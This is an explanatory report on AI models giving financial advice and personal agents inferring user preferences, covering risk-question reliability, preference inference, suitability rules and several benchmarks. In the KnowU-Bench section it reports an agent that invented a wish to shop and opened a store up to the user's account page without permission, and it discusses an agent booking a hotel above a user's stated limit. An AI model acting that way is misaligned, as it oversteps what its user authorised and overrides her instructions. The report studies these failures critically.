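The other facts in the profile also help predict a person's attitude. Let m be the expected answer from someone of that age, education, income and wealth, and let R² be the share of the variation in answers that these facts predict, here 0.21. Since the facts cannot predict noise, all of this predicted variation comes from differences in attitude.

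What remains is the gap between the actual answer and the expected one, x − m. After removing what the facts predict, 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 of the variation in answers is left. Only 0.47 − 0.21 = 0.26 of it comes from attitude. An adviser should therefore believe 0.26/0.79, or about 0.33, of the gap. In symbols:

L = (r − R²) / (1 − R²)

estimate = m + L(x − m)

If the four answers run from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and someone answers 4 when the other facts predict 2, the estimate is 2 + 0.33 × (4 − 2), or about 2.7. If the profile contained no other useful facts, R² would be zero and L would equal r, so the adviser would give more weight to the difference between the person's answer and the expected one.

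Measuring how far the models were from this standard required knowing how each would respond to an answer it could fully trust, so a line was added to the prompt saying that answers to the question were very reliable. Five models reacted to the answer about as strongly as they had without the line, which suggests that they had not been discounting it. The two Claude models had been discounting it slightly, but by much less than the formula would. If each model's response to the "very reliable" prompt is taken as its response to a person's true attitude, advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

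This result is less certain than the movement itself, because a model may have ignored the extra line or taken it as a request to rely on the answer even more. The result also depends on r, which would be too low if many of the people who changed their answer had really changed their attitude. Even if r were 0.8, higher than in any single-question retest the authors know of, six of the models would still move their advice 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as the formula allows, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right. The formula also relies on each model's own estimate of how much stock suits a given attitude, so advice could pass this test and still be bad.

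### Three ways to steady the advice

The simplest remedy Bakshi and colleagues tried was a warning in the prompt that answers to the risk question are not very reliable. The warning made six models' advice considerably steadier but had little effect on the seventh, GPT-6.1 Sol. But the models gave more weight to age and moved everyone towards a similar middling share of stocks, whereas the formula replaces the answer with a careful estimate from the client's other facts. For clients who had said they would take no financial risk, the average recommended share of stocks rose from 4% to 22%.

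The researchers then gave the models more answers from the Basel and Berlin participants, about how likely each person was to put money into a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. The advice for a given person varied less, but for most models the differences in advice between people shrank by about as much. The recommended share of stocks also fell by 6 to 12 points on average. The extra answers therefore made the advice more cautious, but not clearly more stable relative to the differences between people. These questions were about particular products, so several good questions about risk tolerance might still help.

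The third remedy was to ask the client about the discrepancy. The authors tested this on 200 of the American households, showing the models both an earlier answer and a current one. The two answers matched for some clients and differed by one level for others. When asked, clients whose answers differed either called the difference a misunderstanding or confirmed that it was a deliberate change. Good advice should stay the same after a misunderstanding and shift after a deliberate change.

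| What the model received | Movement after a misunderstanding | Movement after a deliberate change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two answers | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| The answers and a warning about noise | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| The answers, a clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

Without the clarifying question, a model cannot tell the two kinds of client apart, so anything that steadies its advice for one also makes it less responsive to the other. Asking the question removed nearly all of the unwanted changes in advice and kept the wanted ones. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, which suggests that having the information mattered more than getting it through conversation.

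A real client would be harder to deal with than the scripted ones, whose replies were all clear. The authors also supplied the question, so the test does not show that a model would think to ask it. The question offered uncertainty as a third explanation, but none of the scripted clients chose it. A client who truthfully answers "I'm not sure, it depends on the week" gives the adviser little basis for a decision.

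Even so, the result supports what FINRA and ESMA already expect of firms with human advisers, which is to go back to the client when information conflicts. An agent that remembers earlier answers could do the same when a new answer conflicts with them. It would need to ask only when the conflict would change what it does.

Bakshi and colleagues also recommend averaging several answers, though they did not test this. If three equally good questions each had a reliability of 0.47, their average would have a reliability of 3 × 0.47 / (1 + 2 × 0.47), or about 0.73. For returning clients, they suggest keeping past answers to the same question and averaging them with the new one. ESMA requires firms to keep client information up to date, but a firm that replaces the old answer with the latest one still relies on a single noisy answer. Averaging the two would raise the reliability to about 0.64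 if the client's attitude had not changed. If it had, the average would reflect only half the change, which is another reason to ask the client whether it has changed.

### When a correction overrides the client

Bakshi and colleagues point out that moving a client from 4% to 22% in stocks can be either a correction or an override. The higher figure may be closer to what he wants if he misread the question, but the adviser has ignored him if he meant his answer. Neither the answer alone nor the formula shows which is true. Two clients who both answer 1 when their other facts predict 2 get the same estimate of 1.67, even if one ticked the wrong box and the other has seen a parent lose everything.

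The formula reduces the average error over many customers, which matters to a firm that manages thousands of accounts. But a suitability duty is owed to each customer, and a lower average error does little to justify overruling a particular one. The paper accepts that a firm may still choose to give a customer's answer less weight. It recommends doing this with an explicit calculation in the firm's own software, which others can check and the firm can explain to the customer, rather than with a warning in the prompt, which has side effects that are hard to predict.

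They also hold that risk tolerance is for the client to state, while an adviser can estimate risk capacity from age, income and wealth. Under the existing rules, a broker must not recommend an investment that an eager customer cannot afford, but Rule 2111 does not require a broker to give a cautious customer more risk because she could afford it. An agent could likewise treat a user's refusal of risk as a limit until the user says otherwise, and question an unusually large appetite for risk. But a 30-year-old who ticked the most cautious box by mistake might then hold almost no stocks for decades if nobody asked again.

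The formula also treats every answer as a measurement of something the person cannot report exactly. This is reasonable when people rate their own attitude to risk, but much less reasonable when they give an instruction. A user who tells an agent never to spend more than $200 a night on a hotel has set a limit. If the agent books a room at $230 because people of her age and income usually spend more, it is disobeying her, however good its statistics are. Many of the things people tell a personal agent are instructions of this kind. Others, such as "I like quiet hotels", are closer to the risk question and leave the agent more room to interpret.

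### What a model assumes when nobody answers

An adviser who recommends what share of a portfolio to put in stocks without knowing the client's risk tolerance is assuming one. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, looked at what language models might assume by default. They told three models to imagine being an individual investor and had each complete a customer questionnaire from the brokerage firm Charles Schwab 100 times. The questionnaire has two questions about time horizon and five about risk tolerance.

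GPT-4o had the highest average risk score, 24.7, which is moderately aggressive on the questionnaire's scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 20.0 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 19.7, both in the moderate range. GPT-4o's answers varied most between runs, while Gemini's hardly varied. Nearly all the answers described a long-term investor.

These profiles changed when the researchers described the investor. Average scores fell to between 9 and 11 for an investor described as risk-averse and rose to between 34 and 39 for one described as risk-seeking. The scores also changed in response to facts that do not determine an investor's risk profile. With GPT-4o, the average score was 29.6 for an investor of above-average wealth and 13.2 for one of below-average wealth, although the prompt said nothing else about either person. The difference was even larger for the other two models. Someone with little money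 can afford to lose less, but the models also changed their answers to questions about willingness to take risks and knowledge of investing.

A broker who did this when a customer declined to answer would be making the kind of assumption FINRA forbids. The study is weaker evidence about advice, because the models were playing investors, not advising them. All three models also date from 2024, so we can infer little from their scores about the models people use now. A company could still run the same questionnaire on its current model to learn which way it leans.

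A more informative test would give the adviser a profile with a gap in it. Every profile in the audit by Bakshi and colleagues contained an answer about risk, and Cho and colleagues did not ask for any recommendations. A reviewer could delete the risk answer from the audit's profiles, allow the model to reply with a question, and count how often it asks for the missing fact before recommending anything.

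## Inferring what users want from what they do

An agent can look for missing facts about its user in the user's records instead of asking. A year of bank transactions shows roughly what someone earns and owes, and a calendar may show why she will need cash in March. Mail, purchases and screen contents can add much more. The user may not know that the agent has built a profile of her.

### From a trace to an action

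*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental phone agent that takes a screenshot before and after each of the user's taps. A model writes a sentence about what the user did and why. Another model groups these sentences into intentions, such as finding a restaurant and then booking a taxi, which the agent stores. A model then predicts the next intention from up to 50 earlier ones, the time, and a short written profile of the user's habits. When the user next turns on the phone, the agent suggests the predicted task. If the user accepts, the agent carries it out by tapping through the app.

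Each step treats the previous step's guess as a fact. Suppose a man opens a shopping app to return a pair of shoes, and the first model records that he wants to buy a pair. The memory now contains that mistake, and nothing passed to the later steps marks it as wrong. A commercial agent may combine these steps in a single run of one language model, but it still has to guess the user's purpose.

### The standard model of choice

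Research on inferring preferences usually assumes that people tend to choose what is worth more to them, but not every time. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) sets out the usual formula, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality. If v(c) is the value of option c to the user, then

P(user chooses c) = exp(b × v(c)) / sum of exp(b × v(k)) over all options k

The number b describes how reliably the person chooses well. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, a b of zero means the person chooses at random, and an infinite b means they always pick the best option. If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, the person picks the better one 73% of the time when b is 1 and 95% when b is 3.

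The formula assumes that mistakes are random and that people make large ones less often. Someone may pick the slightly worse of two lunches, but will rarely pick a much worse one. The formula doesn't account for a person who repeatedly errs in the same direction.

To infer a preference, an agent uses the formula in reverse. Suppose it thinks a traveller is equally likely to value the train one unit more than the plane or one unit less, and she then takes the train three times. If b is 1, those choices are about 20 (e³) times as likely if she prefers the train as if she prefers the plane, so the agent becomes 95% sure that she prefers the train. If b is 3, the ratio is about 8,100 (e⁹), and the agent becomes 99.99% sure. But if she took the train because her employer pays only for trains, the agent has mistaken the employer's travel policy for her taste, and a higher b only makes it more confident.

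Setting b too high is more dangerous than setting it too low. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that when a person chooses badly, the probability the model assigns to that choice under the person's true preferences shrinks exponentially as b rises. A low b makes the agent cautious, which does less harm. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods for training models from human feedback use one fixed b, and proposes a lower value where the feedback is likely to be unreliable.

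Changing b does not help much if the mistakes aren't random. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that assuming the wrong kind of error harmed inference far more than the errors themselves. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and took a nearby reward, unaware of a larger one further away. Inference using the standard model therefore valued the two rewards about equally. Some biases made preferences easier to infer when the observer knew which bias the person had.

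### Preferences or mistakes

An agent cannot separate a user's preferences from the user's biases using behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

An investor who sells all his shares after the market falls by 20% may have acted on a dislike of losses, or he may want long-term growth and have panicked. An adviser who believes the first explanation would move him into bonds, while one who believes the second would put him back into shares and look for a way to stop him selling next time.

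Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using two functions. The reward function, R, gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and includes every bias, memory lapse and false belief. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more data cannot help.

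A person's behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences R, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour from R. So without some assumption about how people go wrong, an agent cannot rule out a large loss. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some possible set of preferences.

The natural objection is that such a planner is contrived and that a sensible observer would prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes R and p together. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any:

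- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants exactly what they do and always chooses perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do and always chooses as badly as possible.

We can't use simplicity to tell a sensible account of someone's preferences from its exact opposite. Let −p be a planner that treats every reward as its negative, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the preferences and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

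They also conjecture, without proving it, that a sensible explanation would be longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers changed what participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

An observer therefore needs assumptions from outside the behaviour about what people usually want and what counts as a mistake. People share many of these assumptions, which is how they can tell that a friend who missed a train wanted to catch it. A language model has probably picked up many of them from human writing, so the result does not mean that an agent will think its user wants the opposite of everything. The result matters more in cases like the investor's, where both explanations are reasonable and further sales might not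 show which is correct.

Other kinds of evidence can help show what a user wants. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model to infer goals directly from behaviour, using examples from tasks where the goal is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their preferences up to a constant, but such results require knowing how the person turns preferences into choices. A personal agent can more easily ask the investor whether he regrets the sale.

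### How agents misread records

Choices show what people value only in light of the options and information they had. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when the data omit a relevant fact, its influence can be mistaken for a preference. The traveller's supposed love of trains, for example, reflected her employer's rules. Ordinary household records can lead to the same mistake.

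| Error | What the records show | What the agent infers | What it doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A habit read as a wish | A man orders takeaway most weeknights | He would like dinner ordered automatically | He is trying to cook more |
| A gift read as taste | A woman buys fishing tackle | She enjoys fishing | It was for her father's birthday |
| A household read as one person | One account orders both steak and vegetarian meals | The customer eats anything | Two people share the account, and one is vegetarian |
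| Old data | Two years of train tickets to Leeds | She commutes to Leeds | She changed jobs last month |
| A sensitive fact from unrelated records | A cancelled wine order, a clinic appointment and a purchase of vitamins | She is pregnant | She has not told anyone |

The guess about the pregnancy may do harm even if it is right, so making the agent more accurate would not solve the problem. If the agent shows offers for prams on a shared tablet, her family could find out before she has decided to tell them. In *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that an assistant with access to several parts of someone's life can combine facts that no single service could. They ask which inferences should remain unavailable unless the user explicitly authorises them.

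Habits are hard for a different reason. An agent that expects the man to order takeaway tonight will usually be right, even though he wishes he wouldn't. An agent that mistakes this habit for a preference would still score well on a test of predicting what people do next.

### Predicting the next intention

The test by Yan and colleagues has this weakness, but its data come from real people. A smartphone manufacturer recorded 90 volunteers in March and April 2024 and asked them to type what they were trying to do each time they switched apps. The researchers sorted the answers into about 120 categories and trained several small models to predict the next one.

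The best model chose the right category 54.2% of the time for people whose earlier data it was trained on, and 43.6% of the time for ten people who were not in its training data. Giving another model a written profile of each user raised its accuracy only from 53.1% to 55.5%. The profiles helped predict broad categories, such as whether someone would go shopping, but did little to improve predictions of the details.

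In a test of the whole process, from reading screens to finishing the predicted task, the best combination succeeded 22.7% of the time. When the researchers gave the agent the true intention, success rose to 47.6%. Wrong predictions caused many of the failures, but the agent still failed more than half the time without them. Current models are far larger and would probably be better at both predicting intentions and carrying them out.

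### Needs that users leave unstated

Some inferences spare people from repeating themselves. *π-BENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks for five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each user had 20 work sessions with the agent. The tasks contained 524 hidden needs, such as a file format the user had chosen in an earlier session. An agent got credit if it met a need without being told or asked a question aimed at that need, but not if the user had to bring it up.

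Average scores ranged from 43.1% for Kimi K2.5 to 67.0% for GPT-5.4. The models seldom asked the simulated user questions. Depending on the model, their questions revealed only 8% to 12% of the hidden needs, while the user had to volunteer 26% to 47%.

In a further test, removing earlier sessions that a later task depended on lowered the average score by 9.5 points across the three models compared. The quality of the finished work fell by only 2.5 points, because the simulated user eventually supplied the missing information. The history had mostly saved the user from having to explain again, which is what people want from a personal agent.

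However, the score does not penalize an agent for acting on a need the user does not have, so an agent that acted on every guess could score well. *π-BENCH* itself warns that an agent that infers too much may act beyond the user's intent.

### An invented wish to shop

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) penalised unwanted help. It used four fictional users (a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother) and a simulated Android phone with 23 apps. The agent could see a log of the user's past actions, padded with irrelevant entries, but not the user's profile. A language model with access to the profile played the user and answered the agent's questions.

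Eleven models attempted three sets of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall. It completed 34 of 42 tasks with clear instructions and 38 of 86 tasks with vague instructions, such as ordering lunch. On the other 64 tasks, it received no instruction and had to decide whether to act, ask or do nothing. It got 44 of these right.

When the instructions were vague, two thirds of Claude's 48 failures came from not asking enough questions, and only one came from identifying the wrong preference. In a typical failure to ask, the user wanted the agent to remove clothes he disliked from his shopping cart. The log contained almost nothing about his taste in clothes, but the agent kept browsing the cart instead of asking him.

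Claude failed 20 times when it had no instructions. In 12 of these cases it intervened when it should have left the user alone, and in four it did nothing when it should have helped. In one example of unwanted help from the paper, the agent decided that the user wanted to shop, though nothing in the user's routine or current situation called for action. It opened a store called Taodian and went as far as the user's account page without asking permission.

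Chen and colleagues analysed the failures of only one model, which newer models have since replaced, so these proportions may not hold today. They also used each user's habits to decide when help was appropriate, so an agent could pass by continuing a routine that a real person wanted to break.

### Acting, asking and waiting

Even a good guess may not justify acting. Suppose an agent believes that its user wants a non-refundable train ticket for Friday. If the guess is right, buying the ticket saves her effort worth 10. If it is wrong, she loses 90. With p as the probability that the guess is right, the expected gain is

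acting: 10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90

This is positive only when p is above 90%. At 80%, acting loses 10 on average.

The agent could ask instead. If the interruption costs her 1 and she answers correctly, the agent buys the ticket only when she wants it:

asking: 10p − 1

At 80%, asking gains 7. Waiting gains nothing and costs nothing.

| Probability that the guess is right | Act | Ask | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
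| 5% | −85 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −40 | 4 | 0 |
| 80% | −10 | 7 | 0 |
| 95% | 5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 99% | 9 | 8.9 | 0 |

Acting is better than waiting when the probability is above 90%, but better than asking only when it is above about 98.9%. An agent that can reach its user should therefore be much surer before it acts alone. Asking remains the best choice down to 10%, below which the chance of being useful doesn't justify the interruption.

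The result changes when mistakes do little harm. If a wrong guess loses 2, as it might for an unnecessary reminder, acting gains 12p − 2 and is better than asking whenever p is above 50%. This is a reason to let an agent set reminders without asking but make it ask before buying tickets.

Some users also mind being asked questions more than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PrefIx*, argue that constantly asking for confirmation can frustrate users even when the agent completes the task correctly. In their tests with simulated users, agents that took account of how each user liked to interact scored 7.6% higher on user experience, as judged by other models. If an interruption counts as a loss of 5 instead of 1, asking about the ticket still gains 3 at 80% confidence, but acting becomes the best choice at about 94%.

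Waiting may also hurt the user, for example if the fare rises. In KnowU-Bench, one large Qwen model correctly held back in 73.7% of the cases that called for restraint, but it acted in only 31.8% of those where the user needed help, so such an agent would avoid expensive mistakes mainly by doing too little.

The calculation also depends on p being accurate, and an agent's confidence may not be. Yan and colleagues had a model rate each predicted intention from 0 to 1 and discarded those below 0.80. Only 14% of the predictions remained, and the agent completed 34.6% of those tasks. Some failures came from poor execution, since the agent succeeded only 47.6% of the time even when given the true intention. If it executed the remaining tasks equally well, about 73% of the predictions were right (0.346/0.476). That would justify asking about the train ticket, but not buying it.

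### Could an inferred profile satisfy the duty?

The duty to know your customer calls for reasonable diligence, and for some facts, such as income and debts, a bank statement is more reliable than the customer's memory. ESMA already accepts past transactions as a source of information, as long as the client can correct the result.

Behaviour can also reveal things that a questionnaire misses. Someone ordering lunch may not think to mention peanuts, but in one of the KnowU-Bench logs a user repeatedly asks for meals without them. An agent would be careless to ignore this because the user had never stated it as a preference. The investor who sold in a falling market may sincerely report a high tolerance for risk, but answers to that question are noisy. The sale gives his adviser a reason to ask what happened and whether he would do it again, and his reply could be more informative than either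 the questionnaire answer or the sale alone.

Purposes and plans are harder to infer from behavior. The agent could not tell from the emails about flats that they were for the woman's brother, or from her balance that she needed the money in March. She could have told it both facts in a sentence. An agent that guesses a fact it could easily have confirmed has hardly been diligent. An inferred profile could therefore satisfy part of the duty, but the agent should treat anything that depends on the user's intentions as provisional until the user confirms it, at least when a mistake would be expensive.

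Liu and colleagues propose giving users more control over such profiles. Online services usually store preferences as numbers inside a model, which customers can't read or correct. An assistant could instead keep a profile in ordinary language, along with temporary goals, exclusions and limits on what it may do. Users could see which entries they had stated and which the system had inferred, correct mistakes, and decide how long an entry should last. They set out a research agenda and do not test whether people would use these controls.

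An editable profile would help most when the user immediately recognises the mistake. The woman who bought fishing tackle could delete fishing from her hobbies, and the commuter could remove Leeds. The investor would benefit less, because he may not know whether he panicked or discovered that he dislikes risk.

A profile that users can read and edit would also help only those who look at it. A client who corrects a form during a meeting with an adviser knows that the recommendation depends on it, but a user may never open a settings page with 300 entries, and the company should not treat her silence as agreement. Deleting an entry may not be enough, because the agent could infer it again from the same emails unless it stores the correction. Other parts of the system may continue to use preferences stored as numbers, which the edit does not change. A complete, readable profile would also be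 a serious loss of privacy if the wrong person saw it.

Many of these problems are smaller if the agent shows the user only the relevant entries, just before it relies on them. Before recommending the locked savings account, it could tell the woman that it has inferred from several emails that she is saving for a flat, and has assumed she won't need the money for a year. She could correct either in a few seconds.

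## Reasons for a recommendation and the record of them

An adviser who knows the customer well still needs a good reason for each recommendation. The rules define a good reason in some detail but set far fewer requirements for recording it. A well-written reason from an AI model may have little to do with how it chose the recommendation.

### Understanding the product

A broker who recommends a security without understanding its potential risks and rewards violates FINRA's requirement of reasonable-basis suitability, even if the security suits some investors, as nearly every product does. A product takes more study if it is complex, risky or new to the broker.

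Reg BI requires the broker to understand costs as well. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin*, a set of questions and answers without legal force, suggests looking at what the product is for, how easily the customer could sell it, how it would probably perform in different market conditions, and what part it would play in the customer's portfolio. An adviser can't rely solely on the firm's list of approved products, because the person who recommends a fund must understand it even if colleagues have studied it thoroughly.

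An agent could meet a similar standard by reading the terms before it acts. The agent that recommended a locked savings account would have to know how long the lock lasts and what an early withdrawal costs. If it just took the top result from a comparison site, it would be like an adviser who relies on the approved list.

### Fitting it to the customer

Under FINRA's customer-specific suitability requirement, the importance of each fact in a customer's profile can vary from case to case. Suppose two customers report a high tolerance for risk, but one is saving for a retirement thirty years away and the other will buy a house in two years. A stock fund may suit the first customer, but it is a poor choice for the second despite her tolerance for risk, because a fall in the market could cost her the deposit.

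A product's attractions are also not enough to justify recommending it. For example, the SEC's staff say that a tax advantage would not by itself give an adviser a reasonable belief that a product serves the customer. The adviser also has to consider things like limits on withdrawals and how long the customer plans to invest. State insurance law contains a similar principle. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Duties of insurers and producers; definitions*, someone who recommends an annuity (an insurance contract that can pay a regular income for life) may not consider any of the relevant factors "in isolation".

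### Weighing cost and alternatives

The duty to weigh alternatives comes from the release in which the SEC adopted Reg BI in 2019, not from the text of the rule. In the release, the SEC called considering reasonably available alternatives an "inherent aspect" of a best-interest recommendation. The staff bulletin explains how to do it.

The adviser should compare investments before settling on one. Comparing only the share classes of one fund is probably not enough, because the adviser has by then already chosen the fund. It is better to start with the range of investments that could meet the customer's objective and narrow it using the customer's profile. If the customer may need cash soon, the adviser should consider excluding investments that are hard to sell. The adviser need not pick the cheapest option, but should count all the relevant costs, including taxes and exit charges, over the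 time the customer expects to hold the investment.

Advisers at firms with very large product menus don't have to evaluate every product. But even if a firm's menu is small, its advisers should recommend nothing from it if no product would serve the customer. Annuity sellers in Arizona have an easier rule and need not consider products that they lack the authority or licence to sell. A shopping agent that searches only certain stores, as Meta's Muse does, also has a limited menu, and its user may not know what it left out.

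The SEC has enforced this part of the duty against investment advisers. In 2021 and 2022, it settled cases with Rothschild Investment Corp. and O.N. Investment Management, which had chosen or recommended money market funds that generated revenue-sharing payments. According to the SEC, neither firm had considered similar lower-cost funds available to it.

Comparing alternatives can also show an adviser which facts about the customer matter most. Suppose the locked account pays 4.5% and an easy-access account pays 4%. On $20,000, the locked account earns $100 more over a year. If the woman has to withdraw the money after four months and forfeits six months' interest, she is about $417 worse off than with easy access. The locked account is therefore the better choice only if the chance of an early withdrawal is below about 19%. An agent that had made this comparison would have seen that its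 recommendation depended on when she needed the money, which it had only guessed.

### What firms must write down

US brokers must keep a record for each person's account that includes date of birth, occupation, income, net worth excluding the main home, and investment objectives, under the SEC rule reproduced in FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-3 and Related Interpretations*. The firm must send the customer a copy within 30 days of opening the account and at least every three years thereafter, with a prominent request to correct any mistakes. If an AI agent sent its user a similar record, it would not have to rely on the user finding a settings menu to correct mistakes.

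Reg BI also requires firms to record all the information they collect from and give to the customer under the rule, and to identify the employee responsible for the account, if there is one. None of this requires a firm to record why it recommended one product rather than another. The SEC's staff confirm that firms do not have to document how they evaluated alternatives, although a firm that keeps no such record may struggle to show that it complied. The staff consider documentation especially important when a recommendation seems to contradict the customer's objectives or involves a conflict of interest.

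Oddly, Rule 2111 requires a broker to document why a fact in the customer's profile is irrelevant, but not why the recommendation itself is suitable.

United States law requires firms to give written reasons for some rollovers, in which a person moves retirement savings from one account to another, often from an employer's plan to an individual retirement account. Federal law generally bars fiduciary advisers to retirement savers from taking pay that varies with their advice. An exemption allows such pay if the firm meets certain conditions. For a rollover, the firm must document the specific reasons the move is in the saver's best interest and give them to the saver beforehand. It must also review its compliance every year and keep its records for six years.

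The exemption covers less than this suggests. The Department of Labor's *Retirement Security Rule* (2026), a notice published in March, removed a 2024 rule that courts had struck down and restored a test from 1975. Under that test, someone without discretion over the savings is an investment-advice fiduciary only if, among other things, they give advice regularly and both sides understand that it will be a primary basis for decisions. An adviser who recommends a single rollover to a new customer may not meet the test and would then not need the exemption. The exemption also excludes advice that comes solely from software on an interactive website, without any contact with a human adviser, so a firm cannot use it to collect otherwise prohibited pay for that advice, even if the software explains its recommendations very well.

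Annuity sellers must record every recommendation and its basis in writing and explain that basis to the customer. These requirements come from a 2020 revision of a model regulation by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the state insurance regulators. By August 2025, 49 jurisdictions had implemented the revision, according to NAIC (2025). If a customer refuses to provide information, the Arizona version requires a signed statement that the customer understands the consequences.

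EU law requires a firm to give a retail client a suitability report before the client acts on any of its advice. The report must outline the advice and explain how it meets the client's objectives and circumstances, with reference to their investment period, knowledge and experience, attitude to risk and capacity for loss. If the client agrees to a deal by phone or another remote method that prevents the firm from providing the report first, the firm may send it immediately afterwards, provided that the client consents and had the option to wait for it.

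The EU rules also explicitly require a firm to assess whether an equivalent product could meet the client's needs, taking cost and complexity into account, which the SEC addressed only in its release. When a firm recommends switching investments, the EU rules require it to be able to show that the benefits outweigh the costs.

| Situation | What the firm must record | What the customer receives |
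| --- | --- | --- |
| US brokerage account that requires suitability judgments | Customer's finances and objectives | A copy, with a request for corrections |
| Recommendation under Reg BI | Information collected from and given to the customer | Disclosures, but no written reasons |
| Recommendation under Rule 2111 | Reasons for treating a profile fact as irrelevant | No written reasons |
| Rollover under the US exemption | Specific reasons for the rollover | The written reasons, beforehand |
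| Annuity recommendation in states with the NAIC rule | The recommendation and its basis | An explanation of the basis |
| Investment advice to an EU retail client | How the advice suits the client | A suitability report, normally beforehand |

Rollovers and annuities can involve much of a person's savings, are often expensive to reverse, and may pay the adviser well. The same features could determine when an agent must write down its reasons. It would be reasonable to require a report before the agent moves someone's savings or buys something the user cannot return, but not for every calendar reminder.

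### What drove the models' recommendations

An AI model can easily write a suitability report. In *How not to fall for the AI plausibility trap*, Buckley warns financial advisers that the report will be fluent and look just like competent work. He suggests testing whether the system recommends selling some existing shares when the client can't afford large losses, wants to preserve capital for three years and still holds those shares from an earlier portfolio.

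In a much larger test, *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) used 1,000 made-up client profiles with details such as age, income, savings, debt, dependants, risk tolerance and investment period. Ross and Lo asked each of four OpenAI models to divide each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts and government bonds to cryptocurrency, and to explain its choices.

Among real people, age and savings tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ross and Lo avoided this problem in their made-up client profiles by using Latin hypercube sampling, which spread each characteristic across its whole range while keeping the characteristics almost uncorrelated. They then trained a simpler statistical model to predict how much an AI model would put into each type of asset. The importance of each characteristic depends on how much it helps the simpler model predict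 the recommendation.

To measure how heavily a recommendation depended on a few facts, they divided each importance by the total, so that the shares added up to 1, and then added the squares of the shares:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

If four facts each have a share of 0.25, the concentration is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, the lowest possible value for four facts. If one fact has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the concentration is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If one fact accounts for everything, the concentration is 1. Economists use the same calculation to measure whether a few companies dominate a market. The result is informative only if the simpler model predicts the recommendations well.

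For GPT-4o's stock recommendations, the simpler model explained 88% of the variation between clients, and the concentration was 0.78. Nearly all of that concentration came from risk tolerance, whose share of the predictive weight was, by coincidence, also 88%. Ross and Lo conclude that stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight across most models. In their detailed results for stocks and bonds, only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano fit this range. The other two models still relied heavily on risk tolerance, particularly for stocks.

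| Model | Stocks | Stocks, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

The percentages are risk tolerance's share of the total importance. GPT-5.4, the largest of the newer models, weighted the facts about a client more evenly than GPT-4o did. The most important fact in its cash allocation was how much the client already had in cash and other liquid assets, with a share of 30%.

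Web search helped unevenly. In GPT-4o's decisions about cash, the share of risk tolerance fell from 82% to 42%, but for bonds it hardly changed. GPT-5.4 Mini relied on risk tolerance more when it searched. The models almost never searched unless the prompt required it, so a company that makes search available without requiring it may see none of these effects.

### Is it wrong to rely on one fact?

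How much to invest in stocks depends partly on how the client feels about losses, so a good adviser would give considerable weight to risk tolerance. Ross and Lo acknowledge that an earlier study found the same pattern and considered it broadly appropriate. They argue that, whatever the right portfolio is, no single fact should come close to determining it, because suitability also depends on how much the client can afford to lose. Risk tolerance, the dominant fact here, is also the answer that many people in the retest audit changed within two years.

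However, an adviser can get a high concentration score by sensibly relying on one fact. For tax-advantaged accounts, the most important fact for all four models was whether the client had an education goal. The products in this group included a college savings plan, which makes little sense for someone who isn't saving for education.

Low importance can be misleading too. A model might ignore the investment period for most clients but always keep money out of stocks when the client needs it within two years. If few of the profiles have such a short period, the investment period will have little importance on average, even though it decides the outcome for the clients who need protection. Ross and Lo's measure can show that a model relies mostly on risk tolerance, but a reviewer would need to look at individual cases to see whether it handles the exceptions properly.

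### Human advisers and their own portfolios

Human advisers don't necessarily tailor their advice better. *Retail Financial Advice: Does One Size Fit All?* (Foerster, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2017) examined the portfolios of Canadian advisers' clients. Clients' characteristics, including age and risk tolerance, explained only about 12% of the variation in how much they held in risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity more than doubled that figure. An adviser's own portfolio also predicted clients' holdings well, even after accounting for the clients' characteristics.

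Like-minded clients and advisers might have found each other. To check this, the study looked at clients who had to change advisers, and found that the new adviser still affected what the clients held.

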